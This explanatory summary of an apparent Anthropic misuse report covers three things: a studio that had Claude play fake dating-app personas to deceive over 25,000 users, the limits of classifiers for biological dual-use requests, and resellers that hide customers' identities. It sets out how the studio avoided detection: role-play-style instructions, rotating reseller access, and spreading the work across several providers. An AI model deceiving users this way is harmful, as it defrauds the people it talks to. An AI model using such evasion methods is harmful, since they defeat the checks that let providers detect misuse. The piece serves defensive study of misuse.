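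Anthropic's September report describes an app studio that used Claude to play invented characters on more than 20 dating apps that promised users real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. The studio got its access through resellers and rotated it. It also used other companies' models, one to suggest replies for paid human workers and another to make the profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with other laboratories, whose own records covered only those parts of the operation.

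In biology, the same request can serve medical research or weapons development. Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot reliably tell a user's intent in such work, so a service also needs signals about the account and the institution behind it, along with stored records of use. It recommends restricting the most advanced biological help to programmes for trusted users. This argument for metadata would hold even if content analysis improved, but the restriction would exclude researchers whose institutions the company does not know or trust.

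Resellers also weaken these checks. Anthropic noticed the account that relayed requests for more than a dozen customers because one of them had used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. An identity check would have identified the reseller, and Anthropic would still have had to infer from the messages that the application came from someone else.
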